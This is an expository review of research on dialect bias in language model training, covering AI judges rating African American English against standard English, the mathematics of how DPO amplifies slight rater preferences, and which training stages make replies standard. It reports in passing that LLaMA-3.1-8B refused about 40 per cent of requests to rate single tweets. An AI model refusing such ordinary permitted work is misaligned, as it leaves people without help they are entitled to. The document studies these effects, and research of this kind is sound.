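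Fully reconciling the studies would require testing both sets of models in one experiment. Each request and each reply would appear in both SAE and AAE, giving four combinations, and AAE speakers would write the AAE versions. If Mire and colleagues are right, SAE replies would score higher whichever variety the user wrote in. If clumsy conversion produced their result, the gap between SAE and AAE replies would shrink or disappear. The experiment would also show whether the changes of direction in *The Dialect Tax* depend on the task or on the models.

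### Judging two texts side by side

A reward model scores each reply separately, but its preference data usually come from comparisons between replies. When an AI judge makes these comparisons, it processes both replies together, which may change its judgement.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,019 of the tweet pairs that Mire and colleagues had used. Three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, rated the content of the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated each tweet alone in one condition and both tweets in a pair together in the other.

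All three models rated the SAE versions better on nearly every trait when they judged tweets alone. The gaps were mostly small or moderate, and were largest on traits such as articulation. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) also reports a small effect (0.18) for the association between AAE and negative adjectives in ten models given housing scenarios.

Side-by-side comparison generally widened the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by an average of 52 per cent. The model gave the SAE tweets an average of 3.31 for articulation and the AAE tweets 1.83, but rated them almost equally for determination, at 3.03 and 3.00. In the pair about being upstairs, one model gave both versions 3 for intelligence, but gave the SAE version 2 for incoherence and the AAE version 5.

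These results have several limitations. The models rated the traits of tweets, and they might judge the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply differently. Other versions of LLaMA did not consistently show the increase. LLaMA-3.1-8B also refused about 40 per cent of requests to rate a single tweet but only 11 per cent of requests to rate a pair, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. The paired tweets differ in spelling and punctuation as well as grammar, so some of the increase may occur because untidy typing is more noticeable beside a tidy version.

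Experiments on other features suggest that direct comparison does strengthen judges' biases. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges favour long and authoritative replies more strongly when they compare two replies than when they score each alone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took replies that a judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then changed its preference in about 35 per cent of cases when it compared replies directly, but in only 9 per cent when it scored them separately. Newer judges also seem fairly steady when they score replies one at a time. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that padding an answer slightly lowered its score with most of the six judges tested, including GPT-5.1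 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Part of the explanation may be that judges rarely declare a tie. Tripathi and colleagues tested four judges on replies that followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave identical scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time when they scored the replies separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons, although ties were allowed.

Forcing a judge to choose between two replies can turn a very slight preference into a consistent one in the training data. Suppose a judge considers a reply in Standard American English (SAE) and one in African American English (AAE) almost equally good, but slightly prefers the SAE one. If it scores them separately on a five-point scale, both get 4, and the data record no preference. If it has to choose, it picks the SAE reply. A hundred such pairs produce a hundred wins for SAE, with no record of how narrow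 they were. A reward model trained on those choices would learn that standard grammar matters a great deal. This effect can only occur when the two replies differ in variety.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by telling LLaMA-3.1-8B that people can express the same meaning in different dialects and that dialect should not influence its ratings. This resembles the test of an AI judge's instructions described earlier. The changes were small and mixed, which suggests that the bias came mostly from the model's training. Telling the models which tweet was in AAE increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in the side-by-side condition, whereas a similar label had made the human raters in the experiment by Sap and colleagues more lenient.

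Kondapally and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model rated tweets alone, the gap between the two versions' ratings narrowed for about half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for the other eight. A developer who corrects an AI judge using single texts therefore needs to test it again on pairs, with each pair shown in both orders, because judges also tend to favour the text in a particular position.

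## Calculating how far training enlarges a small preference

A gap in reward scores matters only as far as training acts on it. In Juzek and Ward's study, participants chose the abstract with more of a chatbot's favourite words 52.4 per cent of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that preferences too slight to notice become entrenched when training enlarges them. Standard theory gives a way to calculate the enlargement from three numbers: how often raters choose the favoured form, how often the model already used it, and how heavily training penalises the model for changing.

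### From choices to rewards

Most preference training relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score, and that raters choose the higher-scoring reply more often the further ahead it is:

*p* = exp(*r*₁) ÷ (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Here *p* is the probability that a rater picks reply 1 over reply 2, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores, or rewards, and exp(*r*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *r*. Turned around, the formula converts a choice rate into a difference in reward:

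*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the odds of choosing reply 1. If raters pick each reply half the time, the odds are 1 and the difference is 0. At 52.4 per cent, the odds are 0.524 ÷ 0.476, or about 1.10, and the difference is 0.096.

### From rewards to replies

If training only maximised reward, the model would always choose the reply with the higher reward, however small the difference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 51 per cent of raters preferring one reply and 49 per cent the other. The trained model would produce the first reply every time.

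Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − *b* × distance from the starting model

where *b* is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the average, over the new model's replies, of ln(new probability ÷ old probability). According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards a single answer comes from maximising average reward, and the penalty only opposes it.

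This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

new probability = old probability × exp(*r* ÷ *b*) ÷ *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. It is the same for every reply to a given request, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

new odds = old odds × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ *b*)

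The reward difference is the logarithm of the raters' odds, so training multiplies the model's old odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1 ÷ *b*. At *b* = 0.1, that power is ten.

Suppose the starting model writes the favoured form 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and raters choose that form 52.4 per cent of the time, which is odds of about 1.10 to 1. At *b* = 0.1, raising the raters' unrounded odds to the tenth power gives 2.61. Multiplying this by the starting odds gives about 10.5 to 1, so the trained model writes the favoured form about 91 per cent of the time. At *b* = 0.05 the power is 20, and the result is about 96 per cent. Both values of *b* are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one of their experiments.

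The table gives the ideal result for other choice rates, always starting from 80 per cent.

| Raters choose the favoured form | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 79% | 73% | 64% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 52.4% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| 55% | 83% | 97% | 99.6% |
| 62% | 87% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

The result depends as much on the strength of the penalty as on the raters' preference. At *b* = 1, a preference of 52.4 per cent has almost no effect. The calculation also magnifies any uncertainty about the raters' preference. The plausible range for Juzek and Ward's figure is about 49 to 55 per cent, so at *b* = 0.1 their experiment is compatible with anything from a fall to 73 per cent to a rise to 97 per cent.

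DPO aims at the same result. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to give the reward:

*r* = *b* × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) + *b* × ln *Z*

The first term is *b* times the DPO score introduced earlier, and the last term again cancels when we compare two replies. DPO adjusts the new probabilities until the differences in this implied reward fit the raters' choices as well as possible. In the first example, the favoured form rose from 80 to 91.3 per cent and its rival fell from 20 to 8.7. The logarithms of the two ratios of new to old probability differ by 0.96, and multiplying by 0.1, the value of *b*, gives the reward difference of 0.096.

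### When the raters disagree

Developers often want training to enlarge a majority. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should not assert it in half of its answers. If raters are trying to identify the correct answer and sometimes make mistakes, a 62 per cent majority is evidence about what is correct, and the model should follow it nearly always. But if they simply prefer *keeps* or *keep*, the other 38 per cent have made no mistake, and enlarging the majority in the same way nearly eliminates the form they chose.

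The Bradley–Terry formula cannot tell the two situations apart. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, it treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared standard. (Their β is the inverse of *b*, so a large β means a weak penalty.)

Suppose four fifths of the raters choose the standard reply 70 per cent of the time, and one fifth choose it 30 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62 per cent, which gives a reward difference of 0.49. At *b* = 0.1, the standard reply's share rises from 80 per cent to about 99.8 per cent. Unless the reward depends on who is asking, this happens for every user, including those who share the minority's taste.

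The pooled rate of 62 per cent describes neither group. *PEBS* (2026) makes the same point about raters who score replies from 0 to 100, where a reward model fitted to the pooled scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person. The groups also can't be recovered from the pooled figure, because it would be the same if everyone chose the standard reply 62 per cent of the time, or if a fifth of the raters never chose it and the rest chose it 77.5 per cent of the time.

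Slightly richer data would help reveal differences between raters. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater in the population, while one is not. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that requires rankings of at least three replies. A developer who wants to know whether AAE speakers and other raters prefer different replies can also record who made each choice.

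Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, which discards information about disagreement. If five raters each independently choose the favoured form with a probability of 52.4 per cent, the majority chooses it 54.5 per cent of the time. At *b* = 0.1, that takes the model to 96 per cent instead of 91, the same effect as halving *b*.

With more than two candidate replies, pooling can even reverse a preference. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every reply, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. For example, raters might prefer an AAE reply to a casual standard one 55 per cent of the time. Against a formal standard reply, the AAE reply might win 30 per cent of the time and the casual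 one 50 per cent. The AAE reply then averages 42.5 per cent and the casual one 47.5, so the reward model ranks the casual reply above the AAE one, even though raters prefer the AAE reply when comparing the two. The Borda count favours replies that few people object to, which critics say rewards blandness.

Disagreement on this scale is common in real preference data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that the average share of raters who sided with the majority was 63 per cent in the MultiPref dataset, 74 per cent in HelpSteer2 and 84 per cent in a set of comparisons between summaries. MultiPref has four raters per pair, and four people tossing coins would average 69 per cent, so its figure is not evidence of a shared standard. Developers can easily miss such disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared two pools of raters who had judged the same replies.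 The pools disagreed substantially about single comparisons but ranked six models in the same order.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* found that two to four reward models together can reproduce the raters' split better than any single model that gives each reply a fixed score. Another proposed remedy, Nash learning from human feedback, does without scores and searches for a mix of replies that no other mix beats in direct comparisons. It would not help the minority here, because when one reply beats each of the others by majority vote, the method gives that reply every time.

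Making the reward depend on who is asking helps, and Kou and colleagues have built preference pairs of this kind, but training still enlarges the preference. Users who share the minority's taste would choose the standard reply 30 per cent of the time. With a reward of their own and *b* = 0.1, the model would give it to them less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Xiao and colleagues tried to prevent the enlargement. They replaced the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many replies, so that ideally the model gives each reply as often as the reward model implies raters would choose it. Their first version failed on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, because the bonus also rewarded meaningless strings of words, which make up almost all possible strings. The model's perplexity was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after ordinary training. A second version applied the bonus only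 to text to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. It reduced the mismatch between the model and the raters' estimated preferences by 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B and 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B.

### A liking for familiar text

Raters might also choose standard English because they are used to it, without believing that it is more correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward as

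*r* = usefulness + α × ln(old probability)

where α (alpha) is the strength of the liking for familiar text. The starting model's probability stands in for familiarity, because that model learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the solution above gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α ÷ *b*) × exp(usefulness ÷ *b*)

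where ∝ means "is proportional to". When two replies are equally useful, only the first factor matters. If α equals *b*, for example, the exponent is 2, so odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1 and a form that the model used 80 per cent of the time rises to 94 per cent. Prestige plays no part in this. Had the starting model favoured *keep* by 4 to 1, the same liking would have made *keep* more common.

Zhang and colleagues measured α with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same request that had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether raters found the more predictable reply more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure predictability and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, with a margin of 0.07 on each. A reply one standard deviation more predictable than its rival was 17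 to 19 percentage points more likely to win the helpfulness comparison than one that was less predictable by the same amount.

In four other datasets, the preferred reply was the more predictable one 54 to 62 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of what people prefer, because those comparisons did not hold correctness constant and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets. Even in HelpSteer, the predictable replies may have been clearer or better organised as well as more familiar.

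Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so we have to divide α by the number of tokens. Without this step, the exponent at *b* = 0.1 would be 6.7, and almost any preference in the starting model would become total. If two replies of 200 tokens differ in one word, and the starting model favours one version 80 per cent of the time, familiarity raises that to only 80.6 per cent at *b* = 0.1. In a reply of ten tokens, it would reach 90 per cent.

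Familiarity could matter much more when two replies differ throughout. *The Dialect Tax* reports a 2.89-fold gap in perplexity between AAE and SAE tweets. With α at 0.57, that gap implies that raters would choose the SAE version about 65 per cent of the time, even if none of them thought less of AAE. The value of α comes from ratings of chatbot replies, so applying it to pairs of tweets is an extrapolation, but the result shows that a sizeable preference for standard English need not involve prestige.

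Prestige and familiarity are hard to separate as explanations because most starting models already favour standard English, so both predict the same preference. A form that is prestigious but uncommon would distinguish them. Raters who care about prestige should prefer "To whom did you speak?", while raters who like what is familiar should prefer "Who did you speak to?".

The words that chatbots overuse offer some evidence of this kind. Juzek and Ward found that the base version of Llama 3.2 used the verb *underscore* 4.3 times per million words and the chat version 124.9 times. A general liking for familiar text should not make a rare word 29 times as common. A choice rate of 52.4 per cent cannot explain the increase either, since at *b* = 0.1 it multiplies the odds by only 2.6, and a 29-fold increase would require a rate of about 58 per cent. *Nuanced* became more than 80 times as common,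 yet participants chose the abstract containing it only 46.6 per cent of the time. Either the participants differed from the raters whose preferences were used to train Llama, perhaps because the participants had come to associate the word with AI, or other parts of the training contributed.

Models also become one-sided when no option is more prestigious or useful than another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests for which every option should have been equally likely, and the models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. A chatbot's almost exclusive use of one variety of English may therefore be a general effect of training.

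### Where the formulas stop being a guide

The formulas describe where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop early. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because training still moves toward the same target. The gap between theory and practice can be large. If every preference pair favours the dialect reply, the choice rate is 100 per cent, the reward difference is infinite and the ideal model always uses dialect. When Kou and colleagues added such pairs to a small model's training, its replies changed only with the largest amount they tried.

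The examples also treat the favoured form as a single choice, whereas raters judge whole replies. Suppose the 52.4 per cent preference is for a reply with five standard forms over one with five non-standard forms, and each form contributes equally. Each form accounts for a reward difference of 0.019. At *b* = 0.1, the model's use of each standard form rises from 80 to 83 per cent, rather than 91 per cent.

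Starting probabilities for whole replies are also seldom as balanced as 80 to 20. Xiao and colleagues had models write two replies to each request and compared the replies' probabilities. One reply was usually far more likely than the other, probably because each token lowers a reply's probability, so differences in length have a huge effect. The reward model's preferences were much more even. In such cases the starting model largely decides the outcome. If it makes a standard reply a million times as likely as an AAE one, and raters choose the AAE reply 62 per cent of the time, training at *b* = 0.1 still leaves the standard reply about 7,500 times as likely.

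A real reward model has to generalise from the comparisons it has seen, rather than score each reply independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simplified reward model, one reply can score below another even though every rater preferred it. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, so the most numerous or influential ones can override the rest. Comparisons involving dialect are especially vulnerable because they make up such a small part of the data. The reward gap that training acts on may therefore be larger or smaller than the raters' choices imply, or even reversed.

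A model may also be unable to reach the ideal result. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty will then push the model towards a narrow set of high-scoring replies. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the people they are meant to imitate. It also reports that where training does reduce variety, the largest drop comes during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others.

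## Tracing which stage of training makes replies standard

Training can make a chatbot's English more standard only if the model still writes something non-standard when that training begins. One way to check is to compare a base model with the finished chatbot. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, compared the base and chat versions of eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families. They gave each version the opening of a human conversation, such as a radio interview or a film scene, and had it continue as one of the speakers. The base versions generally copied the other speaker's style more closely than the chat versions did, as measured by features such as turn length and the use of pronouns and articles.

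A comparison like this cannot separate the effects of preference training and SFT. The measures also capture style rather than dialect. When Kou and colleagues applied the function-word measure to replies to AAE, Singlish and casual standard English, the scores hardly differed between varieties or between stages of training.

To separate the effects of each stage of training, researchers need a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage, and need to prompt all the checkpoints in the same way. Developers do not always release these checkpoints. Meta, for example, published Llama 2 Chat but not the SFT model it came from.

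### A guessing game in three varieties

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, made an early attempt to measure the stages separately. They used transcripts of a game in which one player hints at a secret word, without using certain words, until the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. The researchers gave a language model each transcript up to just before the correct guess and asked it to name the word.

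Base Mistral 7B was right about 8 per cent of the time for all three groups, and base Llama 2 7B about 5 per cent. SFT raised these scores, but unequally. One SFT version of Mistral gained 29.3 percentage points on the American games, 20.3 on the Nigerian ones and 15.2 on the Indian ones. Another gained 36.3, 27.9 and 20.3 points. The gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference training then changed the scores far less, although it significantly raised the American score of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral.

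On these figures, most of the inequality appeared during SFT. But the base models' similar scores are weak evidence that they understood the three varieties equally well, because a model that is right 8 per cent of the time cannot show a 17-point gap. Base Mistral may already have understood the American players better but been too bad at the game for it to show. The transcripts are also not matched, because each pair of players produced its own hints, and some hints may have been harder than others. The game also tests how well a model understands people, which can change without any change in the English it writes.

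Ryan and colleagues record the source of each model's preference data. Human raters supplied the preferences for only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat, and GPT-4 supplied them for the other three.

### What base models bring with them

Unequal treatment may begin before SFT. According to *The Dialect Tax*, recent chat models still solve fewer problems when they are worded in AAE. GPT-5.5, reasoning step by step, solved 91.1 per cent of problems in SAE and 88.0 per cent of the same problems in AAE. Across the eight models tested this way, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

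One possible cause is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Tokenisers keep many common words whole and split rarer ones, so *building* may be one token and *buildin'* three. In a set of matched tweets, the AAE versions averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than the SAE versions. If this difference caused the problem, feeding the model text one character at a time should help, because every word would be split the same way.

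The study tried this with nine chat models. The accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. So the way a tokeniser splits a user's message does not seem to be the main cause of the gap. Tokenisation could still have contributed to it during training, since these models learned all their English from text split in the usual way.

A second experiment looked at what base models would learn from each variety. During training, each text produces a gradient, the set of small changes to the model's parameters that would make the text easier to predict. If a model learned the content of a text regardless of dialect, the same problem in SAE and AAE should produce nearly the same gradient. The experiment compared these gradients in nine base models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

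| Text compared with an SAE problem | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with capitals at random | 0.34 |
| The same problem with every other letter capitalised | 0.29 |

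An AAE version of a problem resembled its SAE original less than a completely different SAE problem did. The last two rows make it hard to read this as prejudice against AAE, because alternating capitals, which are not a feature of any dialect, disrupted the gradients even more. The models seem to react to unusual surface form of any kind, and AAE is unusual in their training text. This still disadvantages AAE speakers, and it does so before any rater has compared two replies. The experiment cannot show more precisely when the disadvantage arises, because it measured models that had already finished pre-training and did not train any. *The Dialect Tax* acknowledges that only controlled training runs could show this.

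### The stage can depend on the data

Research on other chatbot habits suggests that one model's training history may be a poor guide to another's. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B at four published stages of training. They gave it 4,442 prompts, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and measured the share of prompts that got the same answer at least 20 times. (The SFT version chose the monarch butterfly every time.) That share rose from 17.8 per cent in the base model to 35.8 after SFT, 46.2 after DPO and 51.5 after reinforcement learning.

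Vo and colleagues then rewrote each prompt as 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A preference survived the rewording for 9.8 per cent of prompts in the base model and 12.6 per cent at the end of training. The later stages therefore mostly added preferences that depended on the exact wording, while those that survived rewording largely dated from pre-training. The choices involved butterflies and numbers, so a liking for standard English may not have the same history. Still, the result shows why researchers should vary the wording before concluding that a stage created a preference.

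*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. In the version trained to reason at length before answering, SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety of meaning and DPO another 4 per cent. In the version trained to answer directly, the losses were 38 and 23 per cent. The two ended up with similar variety, retaining 38 and 34 per cent of the original. They are not fully independent, because SFT for the second version started from the SFT checkpoint of the first. Even so, there may be no general answer to which stage is responsible, and a developer would have to measure the particular pipeline.

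### Ten models, stage by stage

Kou and colleagues did this for variety of English. They wrote 287 requests, including requests for advice, explanations and creative writing, and produced versions of each in SAE, casual and formal standard English, AAE, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin, Appalachian English, British English and Australian English. The British and Australian versions differ from SAE mainly in spelling. They gave every version to the published checkpoints of ten open models. Nine are Olmo or Tülu models from Ai2 and the tenth is Zephyr, so ten matching results amount to fewer than ten independent confirmations.

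The researchers measured how far a model matches its user with a convergence ratio, which divides the difference between the replies by the difference between the requests. Suppose AAE requests use an AAE form in 40 per cent of the places where one would fit, and the SAE versions never do. If replies to the AAE requests use such a form in 10 per cent of possible places, and replies to the SAE requests in 2 per cent, the ratio is 8 ÷ 40, or 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 would mean they do not differ at all. Phrases copied from the request do not count. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, where replies offered too few suitable places, the researchers counted forms per 100 words instead.

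The ratio covers only forms that a program can detect reliably. This excludes two of the best-known features of AAE, *keep* for *keeps* and the missing *is*, so the AAE figures are based on a few others, such as *ain't*, *y'all*, double negatives and *done* in sentences like "she done told him".

The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B. The base model has two rows because it has no built-in way of taking requests, so the researchers presented them in two ways, as part of a written transcript and in the format that the chat versions use. The last column comes from a separate test with 225 AAE tweets and human translations of them into SAE.

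| Checkpoint | British spelling | Casual standard | AAE, made by program | AAE, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, transcript | 0.171 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Base, chat format | 0.174 | 0.413 | 0.017 | 0.150 |
| After SFT | 0.120 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| After DPO | 0.058 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

The base model's matching of casual English and AAE depends heavily on the format. In the chat format, it matched the tweets at 0.150, and SFT appears to have removed nearly all of that. In the transcript format, the base model barely matched them. A base model that has never seen the chat format may continue writing in the user's voice, in which case SFT taught it to answer the message instead of continuing it. Kou and colleagues count a decline between the base model and SFT only if it appears in all the formats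 they tried. Of the six models they tested this way, three showed such a decline for British spelling and three for casual English.

The effect of DPO is easier to identify because the format stays the same before and after it. DPO made all ten models less likely to match casual English and nine less likely to match British spelling. It could not do the same for AAE, because the SFT models already almost never matched it. If preference training made these models' replies more standard, it did so mainly by reducing casual English and British spelling.

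This norm is wider than standard language ideology would predict, since *colour* carries no stigma in the United States. But after DPO, OLMo-2-7B still wrote more formally to people who had written formally, with a ratio of 0.141.

The models matched some varieties more than others even before SFT. Kou and colleagues had ranked the six varieties by prestige in advance, with British English first, Australian English second and the other four tied at the bottom. In OLMo-2-7B, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by convergence was 0.778 in the base model and 0.845 after DPO. With four varieties tied, 0.845 is the highest value possible, and 0.778 results when Australian English comes out just ahead of British, so the rise means very little. In both checkpoints, the two spelling varieties ranked above the four stigmatised ones, so later training did not create that order.

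The researchers compared only the base and finished versions of twelve other model families, and found similar results. In all twelve, the finished version matched casual English less than the base version did, and in nine it matched British spelling less. The finished versions almost never matched AAE.

### Commercial chatbots answer Nigerian Pidgin in kind

On 2 October 2026, Kou and colleagues put 100 of the requests, in every version, to five commercial chatbots.

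| Chatbot | British spelling | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

All five chatbots answered AAE in standard English. But three of them matched Nigerian Pidgin more closely than they matched British spelling, and stigma alone cannot explain this because Pidgin is stigmatised too. Linguists often class Nigerian Pidgin as a separate language, and the chatbots may be treating it as one, since they normally answer French in French. AAE is close enough to SAE that a model can treat it as SAE with mistakes. This explanation is a guess, and outsiders cannot trace the behaviour to a stage of training without the companies'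 checkpoints.

The open models could still write AAE. When the instructions explicitly asked for a reply in AAE, OLMo-2-7B after DPO used AAE features at 57 per cent of the rate found in real AAE text, compared with about 1 per cent by default. Tülu-3-8B reached 59 per cent and OLMo-3-7B 41 per cent. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style barely raised the rate. These rates show that the models can produce AAE features, but they don't measure whether an AAE speaker would find the replies natural.

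### What DPO made more likely

Models can have different preferences even if all their replies are in standard English, so Kou and colleagues also examined the probabilities. They took a standard reply to each request, rewrote it in the user's variety, and calculated how much DPO had raised or lowered the probability of each version. Their score is the DPO score introduced earlier, averaged over the tokens in the reply.

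From these scores they calculated a matching bonus. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Who is asking | Score for "who keep dragging you" | Score for "who keeps dragging you" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE user | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| SAE user | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

The matching bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.02. DPO has lowered the probability of *keep* for both users, and slightly more for the user who writes that way. If both differences had been −0.06, the bonus would have been zero, even though DPO had made *keep* less likely for everybody. The bonus therefore measures whether training rewards a match with the user, but not whether it favours standard English overall, which is the most important question for the claim about entrenchment.

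The bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten models. In OLMo-2-7B it was −0.018 per token, or −1.8 over a 100-token reply, which corresponds to a sixfold change in the odds. The bonus for Singlish was negative in six models. The bonus for British and Australian spelling was not detectably negative in nine models.

The exception for AAE was OLMo-2-32B, where DPO favoured matching every variety, and Singlish most of all. In that model, DPO had made unlikely replies more likely in general, and the dialect replies were among the least likely. The researchers therefore estimated how much more DPO would favour matching British and Australian spelling than matching the stigmatised varieties, AAE and Singlish, if all the replies had started out equally likely and equally long. After this adjustment, DPO favoured the two spelling varieties in all ten models, by 0.009 to 0.047 per token and by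 about 0.020 on average.

The adjustment accounts for how likely each reply already was, so the rarity of AAE explains these results less convincingly than it explained the reward model scores. But the comparison is still between a change in spelling and changes in grammar. Changing *color* to *colour* alters only one word, whereas the AAE and Singlish versions change verbs and add words. Kou and colleagues point out that Singlish particles such as *lah*, which are a matter of vocabulary rather than grammar, got the opposite sign from British spelling in seven of the ten models. That is only partial evidence, since *lah* adds a word rather than respelling one, as *colour* does.

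Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing a prestigious grammatical form, such as the British "the team are winning" where Americans write "the team is winning", and a stigmatised spelling, such as *goin'*. If DPO favoured matching "the team are" but not *goin'*, prestige would be the better explanation. The reverse result would mean that DPO allows changes in spelling more than changes in grammar.

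The preference for matching British spelling was already present after SFT, before DPO. In OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, the unadjusted gap was larger after SFT (0.035 and 0.032) than after DPO (0.004 and 0.014). Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks added little.

It is also uncertain how much of this reflects human taste. Ryan and colleagues report that GPT-4 supplied the preferences for Zephyr and Tülu 2 7B, and Karouzos and colleagues report that the DPO data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly include pairs judged by a GPT model. These results are evidence about preference training as developers now practise it. Showing what human raters contribute would require the same analysis on a model trained on human choices.

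### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main experiments and published the outcomes. Most of the predictions failed, or held only in part.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| DPO widens the gap between how far models match prestige forms and how far they match stigmatised ones | The gap shrank in all ten models |
| Trained models match casual standard English but not stigmatised varieties | They matched neither to any extent |
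| Replies to dialect users are more formal than replies to equally casual standard users | After DPO they were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons |
| On request, models use at least 70% of a variety's features at half their natural rate or more | Two or three of five AAE features reached that rate |
| DPO rewards matching prestige forms and not stigmatised ones | The planned analysis leaned that way in nine models but was statistically clear in only two |
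| Adding more dialect pairs raises convergence steadily | The three planned amounts had no detectable effect |

The first prediction is the closest to the claim that preference training installs a ranking of varieties, so its failure counts against that claim, but less than it might seem. The rate at which replies matched AAE was already near zero before DPO, so the gap could shrink only if replies matched British spelling and casual English less often, as they did after DPO.

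The fifth row weakens the most striking finding. The researchers added the paired comparison between varieties after registering their plan, and made the separate estimates for each model after seeing data from the 32B model. The planned analysis, averaged over the ten models, gave an effect of 0.006, with a plausible range from −0.030 to 0.041, which includes zero. That analysis covered only four varieties, so it had little chance of detecting a real effect. The agreement of all ten models after adjustment is therefore a good reason to repeat the test on new models, but it does not confirm a prediction made in advance.

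### Retraining a model to answer in dialect

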